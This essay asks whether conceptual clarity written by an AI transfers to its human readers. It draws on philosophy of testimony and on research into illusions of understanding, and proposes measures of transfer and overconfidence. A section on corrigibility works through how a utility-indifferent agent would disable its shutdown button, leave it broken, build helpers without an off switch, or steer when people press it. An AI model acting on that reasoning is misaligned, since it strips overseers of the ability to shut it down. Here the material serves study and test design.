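# Does conceptual clarity produced by an AI transfer to the people who read it?

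## What is deconfusion, and what does it produce?

AI alignment is the technical problem of making highly capable AI systems produce the outcomes their creators want, and no others. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, place it within AI safety, a wider field that also includes governance and preventing accidents with present-day systems. Much alignment work is engineering and experiment, but some aims to help researchers think clearly about ideas such as "agent" or "optimization" before they build anything on them. People in the field call this work deconfusion.

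The term "deconfusion" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on the foundations of alignment. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described it as making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares gives the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. If infinity is a number like any other, the subtraction leaves 8 = 0. Cleverness doesn't resolve the puzzle, and according to Soares, the best mathematicians of 1700 were as stuck as he was at ten. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had encountered the concepts that Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians worked out.

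Two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. If we put eight new items in front of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new items with 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and continue in the same way. Nothing is left over, so adding eight items has not changed the size. Subtraction is different. Removing every number above 8 from the whole numbers leaves eight numbers, while removing all the even numbers leaves infinitely many. In both cases we removed a collection the same size as the original, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer, and the puzzle's step to 8 = 0 is invalid.

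Soares was not as good a mathematician as Cantor and did not need to be. Deconfusion, he writes, "can be transferred between people".

Many confusions in alignment are still unresolved. MIRI describes one that concerns AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Nobody needs to fear that AlphaGo will take over the world, however much computing power it gets, because it reasons only about a board. Some dangers therefore seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what "reasoning about the real world" means. It can't mean that the system's hypotheses literally include physical reality, since ancient humans reasoned perfectly well without knowing that equations describe the universe. Perhaps it means that the system has a small model of everything, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts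 as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares has no answer and suspects that the questions are themselves confused.

The *Deconfusion* topic page on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish, gives the term a narrow sense, a branch of alignment research, and a broad one that covers any domain. Adam Shimi, a researcher with several essays on that page, argues for the broad one. On his account, to deconfuse is to explain a troublesome idea in terms of ideas one already understands better, with some application in mind. The application can be as slight as curiosity, but it determines which version of the idea is worth having. MIRI's own results are mostly mathematical, but deconfusion in Shimi's sense can produce a formal definition, a list of examples, a story about how an AI system could fail, a new vocabulary, or a link to another field where the thinking is already clear.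 Someone trying to make today's kind of AI system safer therefore needs deconfusion too, if only to say exactly which failure they are guarding against.

Critics have used this breadth to argue against MIRI. Rice and Manheim report one objection that ordinary machine-learning safety work also deconfuses people, so research on the foundations of agency may not be the best way to become less confused. Another objection is that understanding which never becomes a precise theory is too far removed from any real system to help align it. Both objections concern where to look for clarity and how much of it is needed, without disputing that researchers are confused.

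Shimi does not count someone as confused if they have a good textbook but haven't studied it yet. If two people talk equal nonsense about infinity, one in 1700 with no book to consult and one today with a good book on the shelf, only the first needs research. The second needs to learn what the book explains, which may be no easier. An AI that writes a good analysis puts its readers in the second person's position.

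### A verdict, a text and a changed researcher

Deconfusion research can produce three things. The first is a verdict, meaning a conclusion that a reader can act on without understanding the reasons for it, such as "never subtract infinity from both sides". The second is a clarifying analysis, a text that draws distinctions, defines terms or exposes hidden assumptions. The third is a change in what a researcher can think. After such a change, a researcher can work through a puzzle about infinite collections that no one has explained to them.

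MIRI's work on logical induction shows the difference between a text and the change in thinking that made it possible. Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Soares says he was excited because he and his colleagues could now write down such a theory, which they could not have done a few years earlier. He says no particular algorithm or theorem in the paper excited him. He calls the paper an "artifact witnessing that deconfusion" and adds that writing it deconfused its authors further.

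Soares reports that he repeatedly met people who had read some of MIRI's papers, tried to work out why anyone would do this research, and come away with deep misunderstandings. He partly blames himself, saying that his own academic papers explain badly what he had been confused about. He also notes that a clarified statement usually sounds obvious once somebody has made it, which hides how hard it was to reach. This is one man's impression of his readers, and it concerns their grasp of MIRI's motives more than of its mathematics, but it suggests that reading the papers did not change readers' thinking as much as doing the research had changed the researchers'.

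In Soares's favourite precedent, Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed them in three lines. But according to Hunt's *Oliver Heaviside* (2012), Maxwell wrote most of his equations out in long coordinate form, and Heaviside, a self-taught former telegraph operator, produced the compact set in modern textbooks. Heaviside read Maxwell's *Treatise* when it appeared in 1873, but he said later that he did not really understand the theory until he rewrote it in 1884, and that he then got more done in a week than in all the years before. He had spent much of the interval working on telegraph cables, but he had the book throughout, and reading it had not been enough for him to understand the theory.

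Maxwell's other readers had a similar difficulty. Longair (2015), in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*, quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought that the theory becomes simple only when one stops thinking in mechanical models. Physicists of Maxwell's generation found that hard, and the next generation had to clarify the concepts.

### Infinity after Cantor

The history of Soares's own example allows a closer look because people have kept misreading the text for more than a century. Before Cantor, mathematicians avoided trouble by agreeing to treat infinity as a useful trick, not a proper mathematical object. In 1831 Carl Friedrich Gauss called it a "façon de parler", a figure of speech. Quanta Magazine's *The Man Who Stole Infinity* (2026) recounts that in November 1873 Cantor asked his friend Richard Dedekind whether the whole numbers could be paired off with the real numbers,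 which are all the points on the number line, including those like √2 that no fraction equals. Within weeks Cantor had proved that they cannot, because there are more real numbers than whole numbers, though both collections are infinite.

Cantor published the proof in 1874, in a form that Dedekind had simplified, without crediting him. Although the paper founded the new clarity about infinity, Cantor chose a title that did not mention the main result and played the result down in the text, so that Leopold Kronecker, an editor of the journal who detested infinity, would not block it.

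Cantor later found a much shorter argument in which every step is explicit. Given any list that pairs each whole number with a decimal between 0 and 1, we can build a decimal that is not on the list. Its first digit is 5, unless the first digit of the first number on the list is 5, in which case it is 4. We choose its second digit in the same way from the second digit of the second number, its third from the third digit of the third, and so on. The new decimal differs from every number on the list in at least one place, so it is not on the list. Therefore no list contains all the real numbers.

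The logician Wilfrid Hodges calls this argument short and lucid, but his paper *An Editor Recalls Some Hopeless Papers* (1998) describes some two dozen attempted refutations that he received as a referee or editor over about twenty years. One writer accepted that every list misses some number but denied that this makes every list incomplete. Another thought Cantor had shown that the same number is missing from every possible list, and easily demonstrated that this is absurd. The most common complaint was that Cantor had put the whole numbers in the wrong order, and that a different order would leave some spare to pair with the missing decimals. That is a different argument, which does not show an error in Cantor's. Hodges did not think most of these people were cranks, and found most of those he spoke to as sane as anyone else. He suggests, only as a guess, that Cantor's is often the first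 proof people meet whose conclusion corresponds to nothing they have experienced or can picture.

People who write refutations are not typical readers, and classroom research comes closer to the ordinary case. In *Consistency and Representations*, Tsamir and Tirosh (1999) found that students' answers to whether two infinite sets have the same number of elements depended on how the problem presented the sets. They then designed an activity to expose the contradiction. A number of students came to see that giving contradictory answers to the same problem was unacceptable, but few resolved the contradiction by adopting Cantor's criterion of pairing off the sets' elements. Po-Hung Liu found a milder difficulty among college students, who cited pairing-off most often as their criterion for comparing infinite sets but still went back and forth when they faced paradoxes of the infinite.

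We can't tell from this what share of readers stay confused, and the share surely depends on who they are. Hodges supposes that probably every professional mathematician alive has studied Cantor's argument and found no fallacy in it, and Soares understood the idea by the age of twenty. But the case does show that confusion can persist for a hundred years after a correct, brief text is made public, even among people who cared enough to write a paper in reply.

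### Conceptual and empirical alignment research

A gap between the clarity of a text and its reader's understanding matters more for some kinds of alignment work than for others. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, divides the work by how people judge it, which is the useful division here.

Empirical alignment research is work that people can judge largely by running experiments and looking at the results. One of Carlsmith's examples is Betley and colleagues' finding that language models become notably misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code.

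Conceptual alignment research is work that people can judge mainly by thinking about it, because neither experiment nor formal proof settles whether it is right. Examples include a proposal that nobody can test yet, an account of how an AI system might become dangerous, and an attempt to say what an agent is.

Whether Carlsmith counts work as conceptual research depends on how it can be evaluated, not on the skill it takes. He excludes Einstein's relativity, though it was a huge conceptual breakthrough, because predictions and mathematics could settle it. He includes the work on logical induction, even though it contains theorems. A proof can show that a result follows from a definition, but not that the definition captures what people were confused about. That can be judged only by thinking and arguing, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak way to evaluate research.

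Researchers now hope to hand much of this work to AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes one version of the plan, which begins with AI agents that write code, run experiments and design evaluations, and with a check that they are not covertly pursuing their own objectives. The wider proposal is for agents to take over a growing fraction of alignment research as they become more capable. That research includes many tasks that people find hard to supervise.

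The result of an experiment is often useful even if it changes little about how people think. An engineer who learns that a certain kind of training data makes models misbehave can leave that data out without rethinking anything else. A text meant to deconfuse, however, achieves little unless it changes how its readers think. When people write such a text, they at least become clearer themselves. "Logical Induction" did this for its authors. When an AI writes the text, no person gains clarity from writing it, so any change in human thinking has to come from reading. Reading does not always bring that clarity. Heaviside had to rewrite Maxwell's work after reading it, and Hodges's correspondents read Cantor and tried to refute him. The question is whether people who read an AI's text can then think what they could not think before.

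## What counts as understanding, and can a text pass it on?

Someone who has memorized "infinity minus infinity has no single answer" can sound like someone who understands why. To find out what people gain from an AI's text, we need an account of understanding that distinguishes these two people.

The philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats understanding why something is true as a set of abilities. Her examples come from ethics, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, but the account works for other subjects too. Call the truth p and the reason for it q. On her account, a person who understands why p accepts p, accepts that q is the reason, and in the right circumstances can do six things:

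- follow another person's explanation of why p;
- explain it in their own words;
- work out p from q;
- work out a similar conclusion from a similar reason;
- name q as the reason, when they start from p;
- name the right reason, when they start from a similar truth.

Suppose p is the statement about infinity, and q is the fact that taking an infinite collection away from one of the same size can leave eight things or infinitely many. A person with a good memory can get through most of the list by repeating what they read. The abilities that involve similar cases are harder to fake. For example, the person could be asked what infinity divided by infinity is, which the explanation did not cover. Someone who has only memorised the rule about subtraction can't work out the answer from it, but someone who understands can try dividing the whole numbers into piles that are each infinite. Sorting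 them into odd and even makes two piles, while sorting them by their remainder after division by three makes three, so division has no single answer either.

Knowing that something is true takes much less than understanding it. Jones's example of Peter, which Hills retells, shows how large the difference can be. Peter is firmly against sexism. He can spot blatant instances, and can sometimes see a subtler one after someone explains it, but he is bad at applying the word to new cases. Jones thinks he should accept the judgments of the women around him about which men are sexist. Their judgments are useful to him because he can't reach them himself.

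Hills also thinks that a person can know why p without understanding why p, but other philosophers disagree. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, considers someone who knows that faulty wiring burned down a house but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Hazlett thinks this person could just as naturally say that they don't really know why the house burned down as say that they understand why but don't get how the fire started. The choice between "know" and "understand" hardly matters for judging readers, because either way this person could not look over another house and say whether it was at risk.

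We want to test for usable understanding, which is the ability to apply an idea to new cases, find errors in it and say what would change if a premise failed. Applying the idea to new cases comes from Hills's list. The part about premises is close to Stephen Grimm's view, quoted by Kenneth Boyd (2017) in *Testifying Understanding*, that grasping how a system works is partly being able to anticipate what would happen if some element of it were different. We added finding errors, which readers of AI-written text particularly need. In a new-case test, readers work on problems that the explanation did not cover, without the AI's help.

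Usable understanding differs from the sense of understanding, which is the feeling of having grasped something. Hazlett's example is a driver whose old car is lurching and straining, and who then realises, with an "a-ha!", that the parking brake is on. Hazlett argues that the feeling results from understanding and isn't part of it, since easy cases don't produce it. Someone who finds a shredded pillow and a dog chewing a scrap of it understands what happened without any such feeling. People can also have the feeling without the ability, and they have an illusion of understanding when their sense of understanding exceeds what they can do in a test.

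### Learning from another person's word

Philosophers use "testimony" for what people learn by taking someone's word for it. In a well-known example, which Boyd repeats, Jenny gets off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult she meets how to get to the Sears Tower. The stranger knows the way and tells her. Jenny now knows it too, though her knowledge is due almost entirely to the stranger.

Linda Zagzebski denies that understanding can pass from one person to another like this. She thinks a teacher can at most set up circumstances in which pupils may come to understand, because pupils have to do the mental work themselves. Hills, slightly more cautious, says that telling people things does not usually give them understanding, because they have to develop the abilities through practice. In *On Understanding and Testimony*, Malfatti (2019) gives the example of a person sitting beside a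 pool who can believe everything the instructor says about backstroke and still be unable to swim.

People can still learn from teachers. In a later paper, *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes teaching by "transmission", which gives the pupil second-hand knowledge, from teaching by "propagation", which gives first-hand knowledge.

Boyd replies that Zagzebski and Hills have difficult subjects in mind. You might be watching baseball with somebody who knows the game much better than you do. With two outs and a runner on third base, the pitcher deliberately throws four bad balls, which lets the batter walk to first base. When you ask why, your companion explains that this batter is excellent, the next one is weak, and the pitcher's team needs only one more out. You understand the decision as soon as you take in that sentence if you already know the rules and the usual tactics, but if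 you know little about baseball, you need to learn more before it makes sense.

Boyd divides understanding into information and a grasp of how pieces of information connect. He concedes that nobody can give someone else a grasp. But a hearer who already grasps the surrounding connections can fit new information into them as easily as they can make sense of the words. Nearly everyone can understand how to play Pong, an early video game, from the instruction "Move the paddle to hit the square." Other things are this easy only for people with the right background. An experienced boxer may need only one sentence to understand how left-handed opponents differ from right-handed ones, while a beginner who hears the same sentence will have to spar with a left-hander. Boyd accepts that people presumably can't always learn difficult things this way, and what counts as difficult depends on who is listening.

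Hazlett attacks the argument from abilities more directly. If abilities were part of understanding, and nobody could pass on an ability by talking, then nobody could pass on understanding that way either. Hazlett thinks the abilities are consequences of understanding rather than part of it. You can predict what a given policy would do to the climate because you understand why the climate is changing. Hazlett also doubts that abilities always need practice, and cites the chef Jacques Pépin's test for how well done meat is. When the thumb touches the index finger, the muscle at the base of the thumb feels like rare meat. With the middle finger it feels like medium rare, with the ring finger medium, and with the little finger well done. Anyone who has read this description can test a steak correctly the first time.

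A tester doesn't need to settle whether the abilities are part of understanding or follow from it, since a reader who lacks them lacks the understanding either way. Another of Hazlett's points matters more in practice. Zagzebski and Hills tend to picture testimony as one person asserting a statement and another believing it, but people who explain something also use comparisons and metaphors, and their listeners interrupt with questions and objections. A long conversation may therefore convey a good deal more understanding than a single assertion, which may convey very little.

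Malfatti offers a different model of understanding, which does not depend on whether abilities can pass between people. In this model, a person's beliefs form a web of the things they accept and the relations they see between them. Understanding a fact means having rearranged the web so that the fact fits. A fact may not fit because the person could not have derived it from their existing beliefs, because it contradicts one of those beliefs, or because it has no connection to anything else in the web.

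An explanation can supply information that a person lacks, but resolving a contradiction in what they believe is harder. Malfatti describes a student who believes that Louis XVI of France had absolute power, and whose history teacher says that the king was executed because a regular court sentenced him to death. The student trusts the teacher and can now say what led to the execution, but is puzzled, because an absolute monarch is the source of the law and no court should be able to try him. The student has to give up a belief, and Malfatti points out that testimony by itself only adds beliefs. The student must therefore do the revising, although a teacher can show that two beliefs conflict, explain why, and suggest which one to drop.

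A text conveys the least understanding when it states a fact that readers can't connect to anything else they know. Malfatti borrows an example from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers, in which an angel tells Isaac Newton in a dream that gravity is not a force but an effect of the curvature of space-time. The angel is infallible and Newton believes it, but he has no concept of space-time and doesn't know the mathematics. He can't use what he has been told, so he understands gravity no better than before.

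Malfatti's model fits deconfusion better than Boyd's examples do. Boyd's boxer has a sound web of beliefs with a gap in it, whereas a confused person usually has a mistaken belief in theirs, such as that infinity is a number like any other. The students Tsamir and Tirosh taught were confused in this way, and seeing the contradiction was not enough to lead most of them to Cantor's criterion. One of Malfatti's referees raised the related case of a student who follows the proof that there are as many even numbers as natural numbers but is still puzzled by other things they took for granted about size. Malfatti answers that understanding a proof is separate from understanding the mathematical fact. If that is right, a reader can check every line of a correct analysis and still be confused about its subject.

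Boyd's account is still useful because it explains why a text can work for some readers and fail for others. A researcher who has thought about a problem for years may need only one distinction that nobody had drawn for them, while a newcomer reading the same page gets only a sentence to repeat. Despite their opposing slogans, both sides accept that words can convey information, including what depends on what, and can direct a reader's attention to a conflict. They also agree that the reader has to bring the background, make the connections and give up ideas that don't fit. Philosophers can't settle by argument how often readers manage this with a given text.

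### When the teller is an AI

People disagree about whether today's AI systems understand what they write, but an AI may not need to understand something to help its readers understand it. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, argues that a teacher can pass on an understanding that they don't have themselves.

The teacher in Malfatti's example, Lilith, is asked by her high school's principal to give a seminar on climate change. She reads the right sources, including the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and explains to her pupils how greenhouse gases warm the planet. But she doesn't believe the explanation herself, and thinks the warming is natural and will reverse. According to Malfatti, Lilith understands the theory of human-caused climate change but doesn't understand climate change, because she rejects the theory that explains it. Her pupils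 assume she means what she says, so they both understand and believe the theory, and they gain an understanding of climate change that she lacks.

If this is right, an AI's text can help people understand something even if the AI has no beliefs. Boyd mentions a view of Jennifer Lackey's that supports this: hearers learn from a speaker's words, not from the speaker's state of mind. Lilith does know how the theory's claims depend on each other, though, and on a school trip she could point to a shrinking glacier and say what will happen to it if emissions continue. She also works out which false beliefs her pupils need to drop. An AI that could do all this for its own analysis would be about as good a teacher as Lilith, whatever we conclude about its mind.

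Lilith's case differs from that of an AI that does research because the scientists who wrote her sources understood climate change and believed what they wrote. Critics of a similar example from Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution, have objected that someone in the chain leading to the hearer must have the knowledge, even if the last speaker lacks it. When an AI produces a new analysis of a question that confuses everybody, there may be nobody in the chain who has that knowledge.

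How much the source matters depends on whether the reader takes away only a verdict or also the reasons for it. A reader with only the verdict has to rely on the source being reliable. Reasons can be checked, and an argument's soundness doesn't depend on what wrote it. But people accept many steps of an argument on trust, as Lilith's pupils did, and a mistaken step can enter a reader's web of beliefs as easily as a correct one. The ability to find errors therefore belongs in the definition of usable understanding, and a good test of readers should include a version of the analysis with a mistake in it.

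### Two measures

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed judging learning machines partly by what they do for people. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) restates his three grades of machine learning. In weak machine learning, a system gets better at a task as it sees more data. In strong machine learning, it also expresses what it has learned in a symbolic form that people can interpret. In ultra-strong machine learning, its explanations make people measurably better at new instances of the task than if they had studied the examples without help.

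Michie's highest grade is demanding because a machine's explanation must improve people's performance more than self-study does. Suppose people score 40% on a task before they see an explanation and 70% afterwards. If others who spent the same time with the raw examples also rise to 70%, the explanation has helped no more than self-study.

Ai and colleagues test the criterion by randomly dividing people into two groups. One group briefly studies examples of the task, and the other briefly studies what the machine has produced from those examples. Both groups then put the material away and solve new cases. The effect of the explanation is the second group's average score minus the first group's. A machine counts as ultra-strong only if this difference is positive and statistically significant. In their own trial, explanations they produced with language models gave people no advantage over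 self-study.

We can use the same subtraction for clarifying analyses. Instead of raw examples, the control group gets the original problem, whatever people had already written about it, and as much time as the readers have. A control group that does nothing for that hour would make the AI's text look better than it is, because an hour of thinking about a problem is worth something by itself. The measure is then

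transfer = readers' score − control group's score

where both scores come from the same new-case test. A second measure captures the illusion of understanding. After the readers have finished the text, and before they take the test, we ask them what score they expect.

illusion = readers' predicted score − readers' actual score

Suppose that on a ten-question test, the control group averages 40%, and the readers average 50% after predicting 80%. Transfer is 50 − 40 = 10 percentage points, and illusion is 80 − 50 = 30 points. The text taught its readers enough to answer one more question correctly, but they overestimated their scores by three questions. A tester who looked only at the scores would see a modest benefit but miss the overconfidence, and one who only asked readers how well they understood the text would greatly overestimate the benefit. A research group that acted on its readers'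 confidence would run into trouble, because the readers are wrong about half of the new cases and expect to be wrong about a fifth.

If readers show an illusion of 30 points, some or all of it may be overconfidence they had before reading the text, so it is worth asking the control group for predictions too. If the controls predict 70% and score 40%, their illusion is also 30 points, and the text hasn't changed overconfidence. If they predict 45% and score 40%, their illusion is only 5 points, and the text has added 25.

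Transfer and illusion can also vary independently. Readers of a dense, badly written analysis might predict a score of 50% and get 50%, for the same transfer of 10 points but no illusion. Readers of a clear but mistaken analysis might predict 80% and score 30%, for a transfer of −10 and an illusion of 50. Averages can hide differences between readers. An average illusion of 30 points could mean that everyone is somewhat overconfident, or that half of the readers judge themselves accurately and the other half overestimate their scores by 60 points.

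### A test on shutting down an agent

How well a test measures understanding depends on its questions, since readers can pass a bad test by reciting. One proposal from alignment research is a good example because it is short, it has a clear mathematical core, and its main weakness is easy to miss.

Researchers call an AI agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, looks for a goal that would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving the agent a reason to prevent or cause the press. One proposal it analyses is utility indifference.

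A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it carries on working and 2 points if someone presses a button that shuts it down, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press it. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. If it loses 1 point of work by disabling the button, it expects 9, so it disables the button. Raising the value of shutdown to 15 points creates the opposite problem, because the agent then does best by pressing the button itself.

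Utility indifference removes both incentives by making the two outcomes worth the same. If someone presses the button, the agent gets its points for shutting down plus a top-up. The top-up is the average work score that the agent expects in the cases where nobody presses, minus the score that it expects from shutting down. Here it is 10 − 2 = 8, so a press is also worth 10 points. Write N for the expected work score when nobody presses, S for the expected shutdown score, and p for the probability of a press. The agent's expected score is

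(1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S) = N

The probability p has dropped out. As long as presses are independent of how well the work is going, the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. It would lose a point by disabling the button, so it leaves the button alone. Once someone presses it, the agent can no longer change the size of the top-up, and it scores highest by shutting down.

Suppose people have read an AI's explanation that stops at this point. Two questions they could answer from memory are "What does the agent get when someone presses the button?" and "Will the agent spend effort on disabling the button?" A reader can get both right and still believe the proposal produces an agent that anyone can safely switch off. The following questions are harder to answer from memory.

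1. *The wire from the button has corroded, and repairing it would cost the agent 1 point of work. Does the agent repair it?* No. With the repair it expects 9 points and without it 10. The agent has no reason to keep its shutdown button working, because p has dropped out of its calculation, and p is the only thing that the repair would change. A reader who has kept the slogan "the agent doesn't interfere with the button" is likely to get this wrong, or to have no answer.

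2. *The agent is building a second agent to help with the work, and leaving out the shutdown mechanism would make the helper slightly faster. Does it leave the mechanism out?* Yes, for the same reason. Soares and his coauthors wanted the shutdown behaviour to carry over to any new agents that the first one builds, and they concluded that no proposal they had examined was known to meet all of their requirements.

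3. *The corroded wire also carries the agent's power supply. Does the agent repair it now?* Yes, if it would lose more than 1 point of work without the power. This question catches readers who have picked up a general suspicion of AI agents and answer "no" to everything.

4. *Find the mistake: "Since the agent is indifferent to the button, it will leave the button as it found it."* The agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. It isn't indifferent to the cost of maintaining it, or to what it could gain by taking it apart. If the copper in a working wire were worth a tenth of a point to its work, the agent would strip it out.

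5. *Suppose that people press the button only when the work is going badly. What changes?* The agent now has a reason to get the button pressed. Say that the work is equally likely to go well, for 12 points, or badly, for 8. If presses come at random, the average over the cases where nobody presses is 10. If people press in all the bad cases and in no others, that average is 12, and the agent's whole expected score rises with it. The agent can therefore gain by making sure that people hear about every failure and press.

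The question about when people press is the hardest because it removes a premise that the explanation mentioned only in passing. A reader who can answer it has probably gone back to the formula and asked what N is an average of. All five questions require a written reason as well as an answer, because guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right on average.

Whether a question is new also depends on what the readers have seen. If the AI's explanation had included the corroded wire, question 1 would test only memory, and a reader could pass it without knowing what the agent would do about its helper. Testers therefore have to write their questions after reading the text, and a more thorough text leaves them fewer new cases to ask about.

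## Why can a clear text leave a reader only feeling that they understand?

Readers may expect to answer 80% of a new-case test correctly and then answer only 50%. Some of this overconfidence exists before they read the text, since people overrate their understanding of many things that nobody has explained to them. Reading can add more, because people mistake the ease of reading smooth prose for comprehension and feel they know an answer when it is easily available. Psychologists have studied each of these effects, and the oldest and best-known result has turned out to depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the test.

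### Zippers and can openers

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth" in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

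In several versions of this procedure, people rated their understanding higher before writing an explanation than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as the names of capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four reasons Rozenblit and Keil suggested for why people overestimate their understanding. People mistake a mental picture of a thing for knowledge of how it works. They can name its main parts, and mistake this for knowing what the parts do. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, so they can't tell how much they are missing. And they rarely have to explain how things work, so they seldom discover what they don't know.

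The second and third reasons apply to clarifying analyses. Someone who has read about utility indifference knows the words "button", "top-up" and "expected score", and can say what each refers to. They can do this without seeing that the agent won't repair a corroded wire, and without noticing that they have missed it. People can also easily tell whether they have remembered the capital of France, but there is no obvious point at which they have finished understanding what an agent is.

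Another explanation is that people answer an easier question than the one the experimenter asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want to know which buttons to press, and an explanation of short-range radio waves would not help. A person who rates their understanding of a zipper highly may be reporting, correctly, that they can use one. If so, people's ratings fall afterwards partly because they misread the question at first and then correct their reading.

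For a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, Meyers (2024) ran six preregistered experiments, committing to the design and analysis before collecting the data. After explaining a helicopter or a zipper, participants rated their understanding of speedometers lower as well, though they had not tried to explain one. If writing an explanation only revealed gaps in what people know about the object they explained, their ratings for speedometers should not have changed.

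Meyers concludes that failing to explain something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it and makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. He also had ChatGPT grade the explanations. The further people's explanations fell short of the understanding they had claimed, the more they lowered their ratings of their own understanding, but only for the items they had explained.

The illusion also depended on the choice of items. Participants showed it for familiar film plots, where earlier researchers had not found it, but not for common procedures. When Meyers added common procedures to a design that had produced the illusion before, the illusion disappeared altogether.

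These results show that a fall in someone's self-rating is a poor measure of how wrong the first rating was, though they don't show that people judge their understanding well. Suppose a reader rates their grasp of an analysis at 5 out of 7, tries to explain it, and drops to 3.5. If their rating for an unrelated analysis also drops, from 5 to 4.5, then half a point of the fall may be a general loss of confidence, and only one point is specific to the analysis they tried to explain. Comparing predicted test scores with actual scores avoids this problem, because the actual scores don't depend on how confident the reader feels.

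Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who had been given computer-generated explanations of an AI system's decisions. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The predictions came from a model that combines the votes of 100 decision trees. For each request, shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had moved the prediction away from the average. For example, if the average risk were 30% and this borrower's were 50%, the shading might show that a bad credit record added 15 percentage points and the borrower's education added 5.

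Such an explanation accounts exactly for the prediction for one borrower. It doesn't show how the model treats everyone else, because a fact that counts heavily for one person can count for little when combined with different facts about another. The experimenters studied 40 participants in person and then 107 more online. Participants felt they understood the model less after being tested on it. Given Meyers's thesis, we can't attribute the whole drop to gaps that the test exposed. But the participants were much like someone who reads a few well-explained examples of a concept and feels that they understand it.

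### Fluency

Fluency is the ease with which people read and process something. A clear text is fluent almost by definition, so readers who treat ease as a sign that they have learned may think they understand it when they don't.

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested this with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly divided each course into two groups for two consecutive classes late in the semester. In the first class, one group learned about static equilibrium by working on problems, while the other heard a polished lecture on it. In the second class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods.

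Both methods used the same handouts, slides and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems and the students filled in the answers. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups and then saw the solution. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then answered 12 multiple-choice questions, which one of the researchers had written without seeing the course materials.

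Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes, but their feeling of having learned was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, a typical student from an active class would outscore roughly two thirds of the lecture students but rate their own learning lower than about seven in ten of them did. The students took the effort of the active classes as a sign that they weren't learning. In interviews with 17 of them, 15 called the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion.

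The lecture differed from the active class in two ways: it was smoother, and students didn't try to solve the problems themselves. The missing attempt is the more likely reason they learned less, and the smoothness may explain why they didn't notice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fluent explanations teach badly. Deslauriers and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study that tested fluency separately. Students watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or spoke unclearly and haltingly while avoiding eye contact. Those who saw the fluent lecturer thought they would remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount.

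Fluency therefore increased the illusion but did not change transfer. An AI that turns a rough analysis into a smooth one may do the same to its readers. Some awkward texts are so hard to follow that smoothing them would teach readers more. The video result shows only that readers can't tell from the smoothness alone whether they have learned more.

In the Harvard data, novices also seem most at risk of feeling that they have learned more than they have. Among students who knew more physics beforehand, the feeling of learning tracked the test score more closely. Deslauriers and colleagues propose that novices can't judge their learning directly and rely on cues such as how well organised the lecture was. Students who agreed that the instructor was effective reported about half a standard deviation more learning, and once the researchers controlled for this rating, the type of class no longer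 predicted how much students felt they had learned. That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because "the instructor was effective at teaching" is close in meaning to "I learned a great deal".

Results from other classrooms are mixed. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a gap in the same direction as Harvard's. In courses with little group activity, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of it. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial in which students also swapped methods, found that medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. One possible reason is that these students, who already had degrees and a year of medical training, were better at judging their own learning. Within the trial,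 however, students' earlier academic performance made no difference to the result.

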